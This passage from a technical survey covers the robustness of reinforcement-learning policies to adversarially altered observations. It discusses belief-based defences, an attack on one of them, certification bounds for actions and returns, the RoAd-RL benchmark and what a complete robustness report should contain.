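The belief-based rule also differs from minimax certainty equivalence, which picks the worst-case state and then applies that state's best action. The belief-based rule compares actions by their worst result over the whole set of possible states, which is the same order of optimisation as in Bernhard's 1996 theorem. In the earlier example with $x=\pm1$ and cost $(x+u)^2$, it would correctly choose $u=0$.

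However, $Q$ depends on the true state, not on the set. Two runs can reach the same state with different beliefs, and so have different future returns, but $Q$ assigns them the same value. An exact solution would need a value for every possible set. James and Baras face the same difficulty, since they need a function of the whole information state.

### What the learned versions lose

If the transition model and ε are right, the exact set contains the true state whatever the adversary does. An empty set is therefore a warning that at least one of them is wrong. For example, the set is empty if the car must be between 0.2 and 0.6 metres from the middle but the GPS reads 1.3, because no permitted error could produce that reading. An adversary who stays within the permitted errors never triggers this warning.

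For large problems, the program can't compute the exact set. BP-DQN, the belief-based method for low-dimensional states, instead trains a recurrent network to keep several weighted guesses about the state and uses these guesses as $M_t$. The network learns from data generated by a random policy under random attacks. Under a deliberate attack, all the guesses may be wrong, and choosing the action with the best worst-case value over them then gives no guarantee for the true state.

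A test in a continuous gridworld, where the agent must find gold and avoid a bomb, compared the two parts of the method alone and together. Under a gradient attack with ε = 0.5, planning for the worst state near the latest observation scored −71, an ordinary DQN using a single state estimate from the recurrent network scored 46, and the combined method scored 176. Planning for the worst of all nearby states was too pessimistic to be useful, but using the history narrowed the set of states enough for worst-case planning to work.

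BP-DQN earned 163 without an attack, slightly less than under the gradient attack, so that attack was probably far from the worst one. Its lowest reward under any test attack was 114. The averages come from only ten runs each. Comparisons with the competing defences are weak evidence of BP-DQN's advantage, because SA-DQN earned 21 even without an attack, while an ordinary DQN earned 157.

For images, the related DP-DQN method uses a diffusion model to generate several clean images close to the observed one and treats these as the possible states. On Pong, with errors of up to 15 brightness levels, it still won by about 19 points, while SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN lost by 20 or 21. Most of the improvement came from cleaning the image, since the diffusion model alone scored 18.8 under the strongest attack, compared with 19.3 for the full method. On Freeway, with errors of the same size, WocaR-DQN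 kept a score of about 21.6 by moving forward whatever the screen showed.

The paper left open whether an attacker could manipulate the policy's belief. SHIFT later did so against DP-DQN. If SHIFT removes a pedestrian from the image, the clean images generated from it will probably omit the pedestrian too. SHIFT's changes to the image are not limited by ε, so even an exact set of possible states built with a small ε could exclude the true state. A larger ε would keep the pedestrian among the possibilities, but might make the car stop at every crosswalk.

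The paper also bounds the loss for a simplified version with a known model and finitely many states. This version considers every state within ε of the latest report and doesn't use the history. In the long run, the loss relative to the best return without an attack is at most

$$\frac{1+\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\,2\varepsilon\beta\left(l_r+l_p|\mathcal S|\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\beta}\right).$$

The constants $l_r$ and $l_p$ limit how quickly the reward and the transition probabilities change with the state, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Suppose β = 0.9, ε = 0.01, $l_r=1$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 10. The bound would be 3.4 even if the transitions did not depend on the state. The second term grows with the number of states, so the bound quickly becomes useless for larger problems.

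The adversary in this theorem chooses its reports using the algorithm's current value estimates, so its attack may not be the strongest one against the resulting policy. The estimates may also never converge, because each update changes both the policy and the adversary. The H-infinity results, by contrast, cover every disturbance in the model and give a fixed controller. Neither kind of guarantee applies to BP-DQN or DP-DQN, which approximate both the value estimates and the beliefs.

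### Averaging recent observations

The simplest form of memory, a moving average of recent observations, needs no training. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested seven defences that change the observation before it reaches the policy. They used three learning algorithms on a lunar-landing task and a highway-driving task, with 192 combinations of attack and defence in total. Averaging the last three observations did consistently well, while some other defences hurt performance more than the attacks did.

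This ranking applies to a weak kind of adversary. All the attacks use the policy's gradient at the current observation, and none is a learned adversary that plans ahead. In their software, the attack also runs before the defence and receives only the policy, so it can't take the averaging into account. An attacker who knew about the averaging could keep the error steady, as in the earlier GPS example, so that averaging wouldn't reduce it. Averaging also makes the controller slower to respond to real movement.

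## Certifying and reporting robustness to altered observations

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong policy with SA-DQN, using gradient search to find harmful observations. The policy kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but it had no certificate, which is a proved bound that covers every permitted attack. When they tried to prove that permitted errors could not change the policy's actions, the proof succeeded for 0% of the actions.

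If the two Riccati solutions in the linear H-infinity design pass the eigenvalue test, this certifies that the attenuation level holds for every disturbance of finite energy. A permanent GPS offset has infinite energy, but the bound still applies to any finite part of the run because later errors can't affect earlier outputs. The proof applies to the model, so it doesn't cover a steering delay that the model omits.

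Neural policies have no comparable test. Their certificates usually cover one observation at a time or hold only with a stated probability.

### Bounding the network's output

The convex relaxation used to train some SA-DQN policies can also certify an action. It gives a lower bound on how much the chosen action's Q-value exceeds every other action's, for all observations in $B(s)$. If the bound is positive, no observation in $B(s)$ can change the action.

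Take a small network that chooses between steering left and right from the car's position $x$ and sideways speed $v$. The lead of "left" over "right" is

$$m=2\max(0,\,x+v)-\max(0,\,x-v).$$

At $x=0.5$ and $v=0.2$, the lead is 1.1. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the first maximum lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. The lead is therefore at least $2\times0.5-0.5=0.5$. Because this bound is positive, the action is certified.

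With errors of up to 0.2, the same method gives a lower bound of −0.1, so it can't certify the action. The action is still safe, because the true minimum is 0.3. The intervals are loose for the same reason as in the earlier example with two hidden units, so a failed certificate doesn't show that the policy is fragile.

Zhang and colleagues report the action certification rate, the share of actions in test runs that the bounds prove cannot change. The rate was zero in all four Atari games for ordinary DQN, for DQN trained on attacked frames, and for SA-DQN trained with gradient search. Training with convex relaxation makes certification easier because it minimises the same kind of bound. For continuous actions, the relaxation can only give an upper bound on how far the action can move.

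Lütjens and co-workers use similar bounds while the policy is running, and choose the action whose estimated value has the highest guaranteed lower bound. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that such bounds apply only to the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong.

### Why certified steps don't add up to a certified run

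If the system is deterministic and every action in a run is certified, an attack cannot change any of the actions, so the policy keeps its full return. If transitions are random, the tester has to sample runs. If every action is certified in each of 50 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the same holds for at least 94% of all runs.

A single uncertified action can undo most of the guarantee. Suppose the program certifies all but the tenth of a run's 1,000 actions. An attacker who changes that action may send the system to states the original run never visited. The 990 later certificates don't cover those states, so the system could lose nearly all its return despite a certification rate of 99.9%.

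Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, deal with this by following the alternative runs. Their policy averages its value estimates over many noisy copies of each observation. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action cannot change if the error's ℓ2 norm (the square root of its summed squares) is below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right].$$

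Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, $q_1=0.7$ and $q_2=0.5$, the certified radius is 0.026. This is small for images, since a change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84-by-84 image has an ℓ2 norm of 0.33.

Similar formulas give the error sizes at which the third-best and lower-ranked actions become possible. The program can then explore every run that an adversary with a given budget could cause and report the lowest return. For some policies, this lower bound equalled the return under an actual attack over a wide range of budgets, so it was the true worst-case return at those budgets.

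The search grows quickly with the number of steps, and two possible actions at each of 20 steps already give about a million runs. The method requires a deterministic system that the program can rewind, and it covers one starting state at a time. Each radius is estimated from a finite sample of noise, so it has a small chance of being wrong. If each certificate holds with 99% confidence and the search includes 100 states where an attack is possible, the confidence in the final bound falls to 37%.

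### Adding noise and certifying the return

Kumar and colleagues certify the return directly, without requiring any individual action to stay the same. The policy adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each new observation before acting on it. The adversary has a single ℓ2 budget $B$ for the whole run and can divide it among the steps as it likes. If an event has probability at least $p$ without an attack, its probability under any such attack is at least

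$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

For example, if a car with σ = 0.2 metres stays on the road in 90% of unattacked runs, it stays on the road in at least 78% of runs under an attack with a budget of 0.1 metres. The guarantee falls to 61% for a budget of 0.2 metres and 24% for a budget of 0.4 metres.

To bound the average return, the program applies the formula to the probability of reaching each possible score. Suppose a game has scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy scores at least 1 with probability 0.95 and 2 with probability 0.8. Its average score is 0.95 + 0.8 = 1.75. Under an attack with $B=\sigma/2$, the two probabilities are at least 0.874 and 0.634, so the average is at least 1.51.

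The tester has to estimate $p$ from runs, and Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs per task and a 95% confidence level. Even if a policy succeeded in all 10,000, the tester could conclude only that $p$ is at least 99.97%, and the certified probability would fall to 50% at a budget of about 3.4σ. More noise extends the range of budgets that can be certified but makes the task harder for the policy. The certificate applies only to the policy with noise added, so the natural reward should also be measured with the noise.

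In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, and in a one-goal version of Pong, the average reward certified for the noisy policies exceeded what undefended policies earned under an actual attack. Attacks on the noisy policies did much less damage than the certificates allowed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak.

The certificate gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side scores 21 points. The bound has to cover tasks in which one error affects all later rewards, but each round of Pong has little effect on the next. An attacker needs about 4.6 times as much budget to win 21 rounds as to win one. Certifying the full game against that larger budget would take about 4.6 times the noise, which is more than the policy can tolerate.

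Longer runs also weaken the guarantee when the adversary's change is capped at each step, as in an SA-MDP. An ℓ2 cap of ε per step allows a total change of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ over $H$ steps. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, if the success rate without an attack is 99%, the guaranteed rate under attack is 91% over 100 steps and 20% over 1,000.

### An adversary that reacts to the noise

The smoothing certificate from image classification assumes that the attack shifts the noisy input by a fixed amount, so the noise distribution keeps its shape and only its centre moves. A naive way to apply it to a run is to treat all the run's observations as one long input.

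An adversary in a control task can react during the run. The policy's first action may reveal how the noise changed the first observation. If that action moved a car towards the edge of the road, the adversary can use its remaining budget to push the car further, and otherwise save the budget for later. The adversary's changes to the observations then depend on the noise, so the noisy observations no longer follow a shifted normal distribution, and the classification proof fails. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their whole-run smoothing certificates don't cover an adaptive adversary, although their tree search does.

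Kumar and colleagues proved that the formula still holds for Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 budget. Their proof works backward from the end of the run. Given the earlier noise and errors, the worst-case bound depends on the total size of the remaining errors, not on how the adversary divides them between the current observation and later ones. The adversary can therefore use its whole remaining budget now without weakening the bound. Repeating this argument gives an adversary that uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation. This may not be the strongest attack on a particular policy, but the resulting bound holds against every adaptive attack.

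### Lower bounds for a risk-averse return

A high average return can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, therefore certifies an exponential utility of the return $G$:

$$U=\frac1b\ln\mathbb E\left[e^{bG}\right],\qquad b<0.$$

A more negative $b$ gives bad outcomes more weight in $U$. If $G$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its average is 0.5, but $U$ is 0.43 at $b=-0.6$.

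The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses optimisation to bound the average return of a policy with added noise. An attack changes the probability distribution over whole runs. The 2026 paper replaces the distributions an attacker could cause with a larger set that is easier to search, containing every distribution within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. Since the larger set includes every distribution an attacker could cause, its worst case is a valid lower bound.

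For an ℓ1 budget ε, which limits the sum of the absolute errors, the paper measures the divergence by total variation and sets its limit at $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$. It uses a tighter measure for ℓ2 budgets. Convex duality then reduces the search over distributions to a search over two numbers. The program chooses them using a small batch of runs, then computes the bound from a larger batch with 99% confidence. (The printed algorithm applies the exponential after every reward. It should apply it once, to the total return.)

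Suppose a policy earns 1 in 90% of runs and 0 otherwise. At ε = σ, the total variation limit is 0.383, so the certified success rate is 51.7%. This drop in the success rate lowers the utility at $b=-0.6$ from 0.87 to 0.44. Kumar and colleagues' formula also applies to this attacker, because an error's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ1 norm. It guarantees a success rate of 61%, so the total variation bound is looser than necessary here.

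The derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. The paper justifies this by noting that an early error affects the rest of the run, but a real attacker could save its budget for a critical moment. Kumar and colleagues' theorem is a better justification because it implies the same total variation limit when an adaptive adversary spreads an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget over the run.

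This justification doesn't extend to every norm the paper says it covers. With an ℓ4 budget, for instance, 100 equal errors spread over 100 single-number readings have 3.2 times the ℓ2 norm of one error that uses the whole budget. Assuming that all the error comes in the first reading would understate the attack. The experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2.

The tests cover Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem, with noise of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. In Lunar Lander, the budget ε goes up to 1, but the ℓ1 total variation limit is 0.95 at ε = 0.2. The adversary can therefore move nearly all the probability to the worst runs over most of that range.

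Policies trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, especially at larger budgets. In Lunar Lander, the bound on the average return rose as the training value of $b$ decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Each curve represents one trained policy, so a small difference between neighbouring values of $b$ could come from randomness in training.

The machine-replacement problem suggests why risk aversion helps. Maintenance costs 2 if the policy orders it before the machine reaches its worst condition and 5 afterward. A risk-averse policy orders maintenance earlier, so the machine is further from failure if a false reading delays the decision. Too much risk aversion leads to needless maintenance.

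### The RoAd-RL benchmark

RoAd-RL, the library that Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, lets researchers combine policies, attacks, defences and measures of robustness without rewriting the test code. The benchmark's three attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step; projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes ten; and a saliency-map attack (JSMA), which alters only the two most influential variables at each iteration. The defences include averages and medians of recent observations, added noise, rounding, clipping of outliers, and a detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones.

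The policies for the lunar-landing and highway tasks came from DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). The researchers tested each combination at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed. The score is the average return over this range of budgets divided by the return without an attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss.

| Task, policy and attack | No defence | Average of three observations | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
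| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Averaging nearly halved the score of the SAC highway policy, which the attacks had not harmed, although according to the abstract it consistently performs strongly. The detector and outlier clipping lowered that score even more. A defence therefore needs testing both with and without an attack.

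Some high scores are poor evidence of robustness. The PPO highway policy scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and defence, which suggests its actions hardly depended on its observations. On Lunar Lander, PPO often scored above 1 under attack because the policy was weak even without attacks and small errors sometimes helped it.

FGSM did more damage than PGD to the DQN lander. FGSM moves to the edge of the permitted set in one step, while PGD takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each and reaches the edge only if they all point the same way. Algorithms are hard to compare because the benchmark uses ℓ∞ budgets for discrete actions and ℓ2 budgets for continuous ones. With Lunar Lander's eight variables, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows an ℓ2 error of up to 0.14.

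### What a complete report contains

The three seeds in RoAd-RL vary the test episodes, not the training. To measure how much results vary between training runs, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained at least 15 policies per setting with PPO and SA-PPO, attacked all of them, and plotted the medians and quartiles. For DDPG, they trained 11 policies and reported the one with the median reward under attack.

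Variation between episodes is separate from variation between training runs. The SA-DDPG policy for Walker2d, trained with convex relaxation, averaged 1,986 under attack over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,993. More episodes would make that average more precise but wouldn't show what another training run would produce. With only three training runs, the true median across runs lies outside the observed range a quarter of the time. With 15, the range from the fourth-lowest to the fourth-highest result contains it about 96% of the time.

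A complete report should include:

- The budget's size and norm, whether it applies to each step or the whole run, and the scale used to normalise each variable. Giving the largest error in physical units lets readers compare it with a real sensor or spoofer.
- The natural reward of the policy exactly as deployed, including any noise or filter, and its reward under attack at several budgets. One budget should be large enough to break the policy, to show that the attacks work.
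- Results from several attacks, including a learned adversary that trains against the complete policy and defence, with the number of attackers and how the researchers tuned them.
- The median and quartiles over many training runs, along with the number of runs and the variation between episodes.
- The certificate, with the quantity it bounds, its confidence level, and its assumptions about the system, the starting state and the adversary. For a linear controller, this means the model, γ and the results of the Riccati and eigenvalue tests.

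If the noisy car stayed on the road in 9,000 of 10,000 unattacked test runs, the certificate could read: "With 95% confidence, the policy with added noise of 0.2 metres keeps the car on the road in at least 59% of runs. This holds for starting states drawn from the tested distribution and against any adaptive adversary whose GPS errors have a total ℓ2 norm of at most 0.2 metres per run."
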